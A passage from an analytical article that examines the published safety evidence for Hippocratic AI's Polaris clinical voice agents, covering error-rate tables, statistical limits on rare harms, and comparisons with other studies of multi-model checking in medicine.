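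These are good reasons, and using clinicians as patients lets the company find dangerous mistakes before real patients hear them. The results matter because, according to Bhimani, the company's chief medical officer, the method allows over 95% of patient calls to run "on auto-pilot".

In the 2026 paper, Mukherjee and colleagues report 306,965 test interactions with 6,294 nurses and 233 physicians, or 6,527 clinicians in all. The calls went through up to three tiers of review:

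1. The clinician who played the patient flagged anything that seemed unsafe.
2. Nurses working for the company decided whether each flagged concern was valid and how serious it was.
3. Physicians in emergency medicine and primary care settled the complex cases.

The system went through four versions during the test. The brackets in the table show 95% confidence intervals.

| Advice | Early testing | Final version |
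|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 80% | 99.58% (99.53%–99.63%) |
| Possible minor harm | 1.89% (1.67%–2.14%) | 0.08% (0.06%–0.11%) |
| Possible severe harm | 0.33% (0.25%–0.44%) | 0.00% |
| Possible death | 0.05% (0.03%–0.11%) | 0.00% |

The intervals around the early harm rates are about as wide as a sample of 13,000 calls would produce. In a sample of that size, a rate of 0.05% means about seven calls in which the advice could have killed someone.

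The 2026 paper cites a preprint, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, for these results, but the preprint's abstract has different numbers. It reports 6,234 clinicians, including 265 physicians, and puts the best version, Polaris 3.0, at 99.38%, which is outside the later paper's confidence interval. The two accounts probably describe different drafts of one study, but extra testing alone can't explain the difference, because the later paper reports more nurses and fewer physicians.

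Descriptions of the calls also conflict. Hippocratic AI describes them as "real patient calls" on its *Clinical Research* page, but its chief executive called them "test calls" when he announced Polaris 3.0. The review process fits his description. Mukherjee and colleagues say the testing came before real-world deployment, but Polaris 1.0 and 2.0 had already made 1.85 million patient calls when the company launched 3.0, so testing of the later versions must have overlapped with real use.

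### Mistakes that the testers didn't notice

The three tiers can clear a call that a tester flagged by mistake, but they can't find an error in a call that nobody flagged. The published error rate is therefore

true error rate × share that testers notice × share that reviewers uphold

The final version's published error rate is 0.42%, but the true rate would be 0.84% if testers noticed only half of the errors and reviewers upheld all of those. In the study of AI-drafted messages mentioned earlier, physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the errors, even though they could reread the text, while testers on the phone had to listen and play a role at the same time.

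An example in the 2024 report shows that a mistake in a fluent answer can go unnoticed. A patient with kidney disease asks what to order at a restaurant. Polaris recommends a salad and lists limits for the meal, including 450 calories and 135 grams of fat. That much fat alone contains about 1,200 calories. The agent probably confused grams with calories, since 135 is 30% of 450. Mukherjee and colleagues present the answer as an example of what the nutrition specialist does well.

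Omissions are even harder to notice. A tester working from a written case knows which symptom to mention, but may not realise that the agent should have asked about another.

The confidence intervals don't allow for any of this, and they are probably also too narrow because each clinician made 47 calls on average. If a clinician rarely flags anything, all of that person's calls will tend to look safe, so 47 calls by one clinician provide less information than one call by each of 47 clinicians.

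Having nurses pose as patients could bias the error rate in either direction. Nurses may pronounce drug names correctly and describe symptoms clearly, which makes the calls easier for the agent to handle. They may also invent more complicated problems than most patients have, which makes the calls harder.

### What zero severe errors can rule out

The final version made no severe errors in the test, but a rare error can easily be absent from a sample. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent calls is

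(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*rn*)

This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, which gives the limit of 3/*n* used earlier for missed escalations. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Mukherjee and colleagues don't give the number of calls for each version. The final version's confidence intervals suggest between 50,000 and 80,000 calls, so the table is based on an assumed 60,000.

| Result | Calls or cases | Highest rate it leaves open |
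|---|---|---|
| A perfect score on one drug task in the Polaris 5.0 benchmark | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| No advice that could cause death, 2024 report | 3,475 | about 1 in 1,160 |
| No advice that could cause severe harm, final version in the large test | about 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

Hippocratic AI's 2024 study found no advice from Polaris 1.0 that could have caused death. In the company's 2026 paper, the rate of such advice for the same version is 0.06%, or about one call in 1,700. If 0.06% is right, a sample of 3,475 calls would contain none about 12% of the time, so the earlier zero is compatible with the later rate.

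A rate of one severe error in 20,000 calls would be very low for a single patient. Over the more than 10 million patient calls that Mukherjee and colleagues cite for Polaris, it would mean more than 500 severe errors. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. If testers noticed only half of the severe errors, the upper limit would double to one in 10,000 calls.

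### From Polaris 1.0 to Polaris 6.0

Mukherjee and colleagues also compare the versions with one another. The last Polaris row in the table comes from Hippocratic AI's *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare*.

| Version | Any wrong advice | Possible minor harm | Possible severe harm | Possible death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris 1.0 | 6.77% | 1.83% | 0.32% | 0.06% |
| Polaris 2.0 | 1.25% | 0.13% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
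| Polaris 3.0 | 0.62% | 0.07% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Polaris 4.0 | 0.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Polaris 6.0 | 0.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Human clinicians | 18.84% | 4.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The human row repeats the 2024 results exactly. The 2026 paper therefore compares Polaris 4.0 with the 60 nurses' practice calls from two years earlier, but labels the nurses more broadly as "human clinicians". In a footnote, the researchers write that both physicians and nurses assessed the human clinicians, but in 2024 they wrote that no physicians had rated the nurses.

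In the row for Polaris 1.0, by contrast, the share rated correct fell from 96.79% in the preprint to 93.23% in the 2026 paper. The preprint probably used the 2024 ratings by nurses and physicians, which average about 96.8% correct. Harder or more extensive testing could account for the lower figure, but Mukherjee and colleagues don't explain it. The change raises the apparent starting error rate from about 3.2% to 6.8%, which makes the later improvement look larger.

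Even so, the steady fall in errors is good evidence that Polaris became more accurate, but weak evidence that the specialist models were responsible, because the company changed much else. For example, it made the primary model in Polaris 2.0 six times as large as the previous one, and it used the mistakes clinicians found in earlier versions to improve later ones.

The step from Polaris 3.0 to 4.0 is the most relevant to redundancy. The company added supporting models and made the primary model a quarter smaller, while the share of calls with wrong advice fell from 0.62% to 0.10%. A larger primary model therefore can't explain the drop, but a new speech recogniser, better follow-up questions and further training might also explain it.

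The type of call may also have changed. The results for Polaris 2.0 and 3.0 match those from the clinicians' test calls, but Mukherjee and colleagues describe the 99.9% for Polaris 4.0 as a rate "across all connected calls". If those were calls with real patients, many would have been routine scheduling calls, which include little medical advice that could be wrong.

The whole system nearly doubled in size between Polaris 4.0 and 6.0, but the published rates didn't change. The newer system may be better in ways this measure no longer detects, since only one call in a thousand was left to improve.

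### Evidence from real calls

Mukherjee and colleagues describe several kinds of review for calls with real patients. Language models trained on clinicians' labels score every call, and people review transcripts, escalation logs and incident reports. Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust* presents live calls as a way to check that real performance matches performance in the simulated tests.

The audits of bookings and forms described earlier are the most useful published examples because they count specific errors. For clinical errors, the paper gives rates but no sample sizes. Polaris 4's error rate for labs and vital signs is 0.005%, or one in 20,000, so reviewers would have to audit about 200,000 calls to find ten such errors. If automated raters did most of the auditing, they may have missed the same errors as the models they were rating.

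On its website, Hippocratic AI reports zero incidents of harm in more than 323 million patient interactions. It doesn't define "incident" there, and the count can include only harm that someone connected to a call. It could miss a patient who took the wrong dose after a call and was hospitalized three days later, if the patient never mentioned the call.

The test results make a count of zero somewhat surprising. In the clinicians' tests, 0.10% of calls with Polaris 2.0 included advice that could have caused severe harm. At that rate, the 1.85 million patient calls made with the first two versions would have included about 1,850 such calls. Many of the patient calls were probably simple or went unanswered, and patients often ignore bad advice or check it with a pharmacist. Some harm may also have gone unreported.

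The figure of 323 million also overstates the amount of conversation supporting the claim. The same page lists about 31,000 patients escalated to nursing care. If those were immediate transfers at the August 2025 rate of 0.26%, they would correspond to about 12 million connected calls.

Correct advice also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. A patient can hear the right dose and misunderstand it, or get accurate answers on a call that never covers the symptom that mattered. Mukherjee and colleagues mostly report improved engagement from real use. In a kidney care programme with 5,590 older adults, a welcome call from the agent raised the call completion rate from 46.2% to 62.4%. That could help doctors notice high blood pressure sooner, but it doesn't show whether fewer patients came to harm or whether the specialist models made any difference.

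### The primary model with and without its specialists

The nearest thing to an ablation of the whole constellation is a table in the 2026 paper that sets the primary model's error rates beside those of the full system. The share of errors removed is

1 − (error rate of the constellation / error rate of the primary model alone)

| Task | Primary model alone | Full constellation | Errors removed |
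|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 3.1% | 0.01% | 99.7% |
| Labs and vital signs | 1.5% | 0.01% | 99.3% |
| Escalation to a human | 7.4% | 0.07% | 99.1% |

If both columns describe the same calls, the specialist models prevent all but about one in 300 of the primary model's medication errors. That would be remarkable, given that the booking verifier only has to look for an appointment in a database and still misses about one invented booking in four.

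Mukherjee and colleagues don't say that the columns cover the same calls, and they give no sample sizes. They say the clinical figures come from audits of live calls, but the primary model's figures more likely come from replaying recorded conversations or from simulated ones, because a company would be unlikely to let that model talk to patients without the specialists just to measure how often it failed. The constellation's rates for medicines and escalation also appear in another table, which lists Polaris 4's error rates next to escalation rates for all connected calls.

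The estimated reduction in errors could depend heavily on whether the error rates are shares of medication questions or of all calls. Suppose the primary model gets 3.1% of medication questions wrong, while the constellation's 0.01% is a share of all calls. If one call in ten includes a medication question, the constellation gets 0.1% of those questions wrong and removes 97% of the errors. If only one call in a hundred does, it gets 1% wrong and removes 68%.

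Results for Polaris 5.0 suggest that this is a real problem. In Hippocratic AI's benchmark, the newer and larger system detected the need for escalation correctly 99.75% of the time (confidence interval 99.54% to 99.87%). Its error rate of 0.25% was more than three times the 0.07% published for Polaris 4. The new system is unlikely to be worse, because the benchmark's 3,400 call transcripts, each labelled by three nurses, probably included far more symptoms than ordinary calls do.

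That benchmark scores the constellation and the primary model on fixed sets of test cases, which is a better way to compare them. But most of the sets are too small to measure very low error rates. They average about 160 cases, so even a perfect score is consistent with a true error rate of almost 2%. A set of that size could show a large improvement in booking, but it couldn't confirm a drop in lab errors from 1.5% to 0.01%.

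In the booking results described earlier, the drop in errors depends on which parts of the system the researchers switch off. Errors fall by 99% in the 2026 table, which compares the primary model alone with the full constellation, but by 73% in the text, where the company turns on just the live verifier. The second comparison is a better guide to what a checker adds because it counts only invented bookings and changes only one part of the system.

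The constellation performed the same as the primary model at speech recognition and at navigating other organisations' phone menus, where both had an error rate of 18.0%. This makes the table more believable, since the gains are in tasks for which the company built specialists or verifiers.

A better single model also accounts for much of the improvement over GPT-4o. On labs and vital signs, GPT-4o had an error rate of 18.0%. The primary model alone reduced that by 16.5 percentage points, and adding the specialists reduced it by only about 1.5 more. On medicines, the primary model reduced the error rate by 7.8 points and the specialists by another 3.1. The specialists contributed most on escalation, where they reduced it by 7.3 points, compared with 7.6 for the primary model.

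Even on identical calls, the comparison would probably overstate the constellation's advantage. Hippocratic AI trains its primary model to take tasks from the specialist models, so running it without them tests it under conditions it wasn't trained for. A model of the same size trained to work alone, with the drug tables and lab ranges in its prompt, might have an error rate below 3.1% on medicines. The company would also need to test that model before crediting the rest of the improvement to having several models on the call.

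## What have other researchers found about using several models to reduce harm?

Hippocratic AI usually changed its models, their training and their information at the same time, so its tests can't show how much the extra models contributed. Other researchers have compared teams of models with single models more directly, but they used written medical cases rather than calls with patients.

### A test built from doctors' questions

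*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces NOHARM, a benchmark built from real messages in which primary care doctors at Stanford asked specialists for advice. The latest version has 100 core cases from ten specialties, plus 1,000 variants in which physicians changed details that shouldn't affect the right advice. Every model did worse on the variants.

The team listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might take in the core cases. Three physicians independently rated each one on a nine-point scale, judging whether the likely benefit outweighed the likely harm. They also judged how serious the harm would be from taking a bad action or leaving out a good one. For a simple urinary infection, for example, ordering a urine test is a good action and prescribing opioids is a harmful one.

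The main comparison covered 20 general language models and four clinical tools. Depending on the model, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. More than 80% of these errors were omissions.

An adviser who always recommended doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of the NOHARM cases. A reply gate that only blocks or deletes advice could therefore add risk, because it moves the agent towards doing nothing. In an earlier version of the paper, models that made very few doubtful recommendations and models that recommended too freely both scored lower on safety than moderately cautious ones. Doing nothing is probably less risky on an ordinary phone call, since every NOHARM case was difficult enough for a doctor to consult a specialist.

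### What a second model added

Wu and colleagues then tested whether models could improve one another's advice. They used high-scoring models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in three arrangements:

- Self-review: a model revises its own answer.
- Serial chain: a second model revises the first model's answer.
- Parallel ensemble: several models answer separately, and another model combines their answers.

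Each later model received everything that the earlier ones had read and written. The researchers scored the final answers with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of recommended actions that were appropriate, and recall is the share of appropriate actions that the model recommended. An answer with only good advice that leaves out half of what the patient needs has a precision of 100%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of 67%. In NOHARM, a severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one.

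Wu and colleagues found that teams of different models scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average than models that reviewed themselves. Both groups had the same final model and the same number of agents, so the extra points came from mixing models and not from having another attempt. Hippocratic AI hasn't published a controlled comparison like this for its constellation.

The effect is fairly small, and because F1 combines errors of all kinds, it doesn't mean 2.6 fewer severe errors per 100 cases. The choice of final model mattered more than whether it reviewed its own work or another model's, and some teams brought no improvement. That makes sense, because the final model can ignore a good suggestion or add a mistake. In most of the Polaris design, the primary model can likewise ignore what the specialists find or add mistakes to it.

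In a randomised part of the study, 101 physicians wrote plans for six cases each, some with help from GPT-5.4. The help improved their scores, but they often left out valuable advice from the model. If they had included all of it, their plans would have scored higher than plans written by physicians alone or by the model alone.

The four clinical tools, which search medical sources before they answer, had the lowest rates of severe error. As a group, they did better than the four best general models. Combining general models in teams improved their results, but Wu and colleagues don't directly compare the teams with the search tools. A developer with half a second to spare therefore can't tell from NOHARM whether to use it for a second model or a better search. The two can also be combined, as in the best team from the earlier version of the paper, which had an open model, a commercial model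 and a search tool.

NOHARM is quite different from a phone call because a doctor has already gathered and written down the facts, and the model gives one written answer without a patient waiting for it. A phone agent has to gather the facts itself, and companies like Hippocratic AI don't let their agents recommend treatment. Wu and colleagues also caution that their error rates describe a selected set of cases and don't predict how often patients would be harmed.

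### Councils of four models

A second study used larger groups of models and counted the errors that working together introduced. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026) gave 100 written eye cases to 12 models, which they grouped into three councils of four: leading commercial models, faster commercial models and open models.

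Each council worked in three rounds. First, each of the four models gave a diagnosis, four alternatives and five steps for managing the patient. Each model then ranked the four answers without knowing which model had written them. Finally, one of the four acted as chair and used the answers and rankings to write a single reply in the same format.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, compared each reply with an expert-written answer and judged whether following the reply could harm the patient. The table shows the share of replies judged harmful.

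| Group | Council | Average of its four models | Least harmful single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading commercial | 10% | 22.5% | 7% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| Fast commercial | 16% | 31.8% | 9% (GPT-5.2) |
| Open | 22% | 38.5% | 28% (Kimi K2) |

Every council did much better than its average member, but only the open council did better than its best member. For a hospital that could afford any of these models, GPT-5.2 Pro alone would have given fewer harmful replies than any council.

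Picking the best model after seeing the results slightly overstates how well single models perform, because some of the winner's lead may be luck. The three-case difference between GPT-5.2 Pro and its council could easily be chance. GPT-5.2's seven-point lead over the fast council is less likely to be chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 12.7 points.

Misaghi and colleagues also compared each council with each of its members case by case, for a total of 1,200 comparisons. In 208, the model's answer was harmful and the council's was safe, while the reverse was true in 29. The councils removed about seven harmful answers for each one they introduced, although these totals can count a single harmful council answer up to four times.

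The balance between corrections and new harmful answers was very different for the strongest models. The fast council gave a harmful answer in eight cases where GPT-5.2's was safe, and it corrected GPT-5.2 only once. The researchers suggest that the weaker models diluted GPT-5.2's good answers. A constellation might have the same problem if a strong primary model has to incorporate output from weaker specialist models.

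The councils were also better at removing bad advice than at supplying what was missing. The published percentages imply that harmful advice appeared in 17.2% of single models' answers and 6.3% of the councils', a drop of nearly two-thirds. Harmful omissions fell by less than half, from 23.9% to 13.0%. (Some answers contained both.)

Misaghi and colleagues suggest that councils tend to drop points that their members don't agree on. The format may also have contributed, because the chair received up to 20 suggested steps and had room for only five. On a phone call, a fall that only one specialist noticed may be the most important thing the patient mentioned, so a system that keeps only what most models agree on could be dangerous.

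A council reply takes nine model runs: four answers, four reviews and a synthesis. The study didn't give any single model the same amount of computing, so part of the improvement might come from the extra computing rather than the discussion. On the phone, all three rounds would have to finish within about half a second, or about 170 milliseconds each. The written cases also included findings from eye examinations, which a phone agent can't carry out.

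### Whether models can measure harm

The ophthalmology results depend on a model's ratings of harm. To check those ratings, Misaghi and colleagues had a second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, rate all 1,500 replies again. The two models agreed on whether a reply was harmful 82.4% of the time. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.599 for whether a reply was harmful and only 0.369 for how severe the harm was.

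Claude judged 10% of the leading council's replies harmful, while o4-mini judged 19% harmful. Despite this difference, both judges rated the councils as less harmful than their average member, and GPT-5.2 as less harmful than its council.

Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026), in *No-Harm-Jury*, tried to make such judgements more reliable by using five models as judges. A small model, Ministral-14B, answered 3,000 questions taken from medical exams and biomedical research, of which 2,849 produced usable answers. The judges scored each answer from 0 to 1 for seven kinds of harm, including false information, invasion of privacy and unnecessary cost. The system takes the median of the five scores for each kind of harm and labels the answer critical if any median reaches 0.4.

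Using the median score limits the influence of one outlying judge. If four judges give 0.1 and a fifth gives 0.9, the median is still 0.1. The median does not help when three of the five make the same mistake, which is a real risk because models often share errors.

On average, the strictest judge gave scores more than twice as high as the most lenient, Ministral-14B, which had written the answers. A judge trained mainly for programming scored false information at only 0.4 times the panel's average, although false information is perhaps the most obvious danger in a medical answer.

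Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa cite an earlier study by Nasser in which each model judge was fairly consistent with itself, but the judges hardly agreed with one another on the scores. Their agreement score was about 0.042, where 0 again means no better than chance. In No-Harm-Jury, the correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.23 to 0.53. The highest was between the strictest judge and a much more lenient one, so two judges can partly agree on which answers are worse while disagreeing about how bad they are.

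The panel called 13.4% of the answers to one set of exam questions critical, but no physician checked those verdicts. Some are probably false positives, because a middle score of 0.4 was enough for a critical verdict even though the judges' instructions described scores up to 0.5 as acceptable. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa acknowledge that even the critical case they present in detail may be a false positive.

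NOHARM also used models to grade answers, and the grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. The grader's task was easier because the physicians had already decided which actions were good or harmful and how much each one mattered, so it only had to identify which of those actions an answer contained. A list also shows what should be there, which helped the judges of clinical notes in Fox and colleagues' study find omissions.

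A health system could use the same method for test calls. Clinicians would list in advance what the agent must ask, say and pass on to a nurse, and a model would check the transcript against the list. Real calls are harder to grade this way because nobody knows beforehand what the patient will mention. For real calls, a model's scores are better for comparing two versions of an agent than for establishing how often either one causes harm.

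### Studies with real patients

In the 2026 clinic study of AMIE, Google's text-based medical interviewer, seven internists checked the AI by taking turns watching its 100 chats through a shared screen. Brodeur and colleagues told them to stop a chat if anyone was in immediate danger, if the AI seriously distressed the patient, if they saw a risk of clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. After each chat, the internist talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

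The doctors never stopped a chat, but they made remarks to three patients. One doctor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and another explained when to seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming. None of these problems was an immediate danger, but two involved emergencies, where an omission can matter most.

With no stops in 100 chats, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The patients were also a fairly low-risk group, because clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. Even so, two of the 114 people who started a chat wanted to discuss one of those excluded subjects, although their charts listed a different reason for the visit.

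Even in typed conversations, the system had become so slow after 50 chats that the researchers replaced its main model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a second model could have done any of the doctors' work.

A larger Google study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), did compare versions of an agent. It randomly assigned users of a health app to a chatbot with minimal instructions or to one that led them through steps to prepare for a doctor's visit. Both chatbots used the same model, and the analysis covered 802 adults.

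Clinicians who didn't know the study's design rated 67.2% of the structured conversations as comprehensive throughout, compared with 50.6% of the others. They rated safety similarly high in both groups. Better instructions therefore made the conversations more comprehensive without a second model. However, the clinicians reviewed only conversations that reached the end, and more than four in ten ended before that point.

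The clinicians' ratings also did not correlate significantly with the patients' ratings. Tan and colleagues conclude that the two measure different things, so patients' satisfaction with an agent is weak evidence that its advice is good.

Studies of voice agents come closer to the calls that Polaris handles, but they have measured other things. The Dutch trial of Dora compared one agent's verdicts with those of clinicians. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a pilot in which an agent called 1,627 patients who had agreed to coaching before a colonoscopy, and 30.8% completed full conversations. That figure measures participation, but not whether the agent's advice was safe.

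| Study | Cases | How they communicated | Time pressure | What the study compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOHARM | doctors' questions to specialists | text | nobody waiting | single models, teams and search tools |
| Ophthalmology councils | written eye cases | text | nobody waiting | single models and councils |
| No-Harm-Jury | exam and research questions | text | nobody waiting | five model judges |
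| AMIE in the clinic | 100 patients | text chat | patient waiting | AMIE's and doctors' diagnoses and plans |
| Visit preparation | 802 app users | text chat | user waiting | two kinds of instructions |
| Dora | 105 patients | phone | live call | one agent and clinicians |
| Colonoscopy coaching | 1,627 patients | phone | live call | no comparison in the completion figure |

The studies that compared teams of models with single models used written cases. None of the speech studies made this comparison, and none of the patient studies in the table reports varying the number of checkers.

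A trial that did so would have to be large, because serious mistakes are rare. Let *p* be the average rate of mistakes in two equal groups and *d* the difference between them. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a standard approximation for the number of calls in each group is

16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

If an extra checker cut harmful mistakes from one call in 1,000 to one in 2,000, the trial would need about 48,000 calls in each group. WellSpan's agent has already handled many times that number, so there would be enough calls. The main expense would be paying clinicians to review them. A health system that didn't want to switch off a checker for real patients could instead add a new one to a random half of the calls.

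### Testing from the patient's voice to the patient's actions

Written benchmarks begin after someone has turned the patient's words into text, and they end before the patient has to act on the answer. Hussein's 2026 proposal for voice systems covers the whole path in six areas:

- whether the system recognises speech that matters clinically;
- whether it preserves what the patient meant;
- whether its advice fits local medical practice;
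- whether it recognises danger and can reach a human who is able to help;
- whether the patient understands the spoken answer and can act on it;
- who is responsible for overseeing all of this.

A test that starts with speech could reveal a misheard dose that every model reading the transcript had missed. The area covering patients' understanding would catch cases where every checker approves a correct answer but the patient misunderstands it.

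Before testing, the health system would define the agent's purpose and which failures count as critical. Clinicians would judge whether a critical failure had occurred, and any such failure would block deployment, whatever the agent's other results. Hussein gives the example of an agent missing a warning sign during a hypothetical follow-up call in Somali after surgery.

Suppose an agent scores 99% in four areas and 70% at recognising danger. Its average of 93.2% would pass a threshold of 90%, but the agent would fail under Hussein's rule if the health system had set a minimum of, say, 95% for recognising danger. Such gaps are realistic, since the agents that Vatanparvar and colleagues tested did better at completing requests than at triage.

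Hussein sets no universal thresholds, which is a practical problem because every system will eventually miss a danger. An agent that misses one warning sign in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of missing at least one in a test with 100 of them, but a 63% chance in a test with 1,000. If a single miss meant failure, developers would have a reason to keep their tests small. A health system would therefore need to decide before the test how many dangerous calls to include and how many misses to accept.
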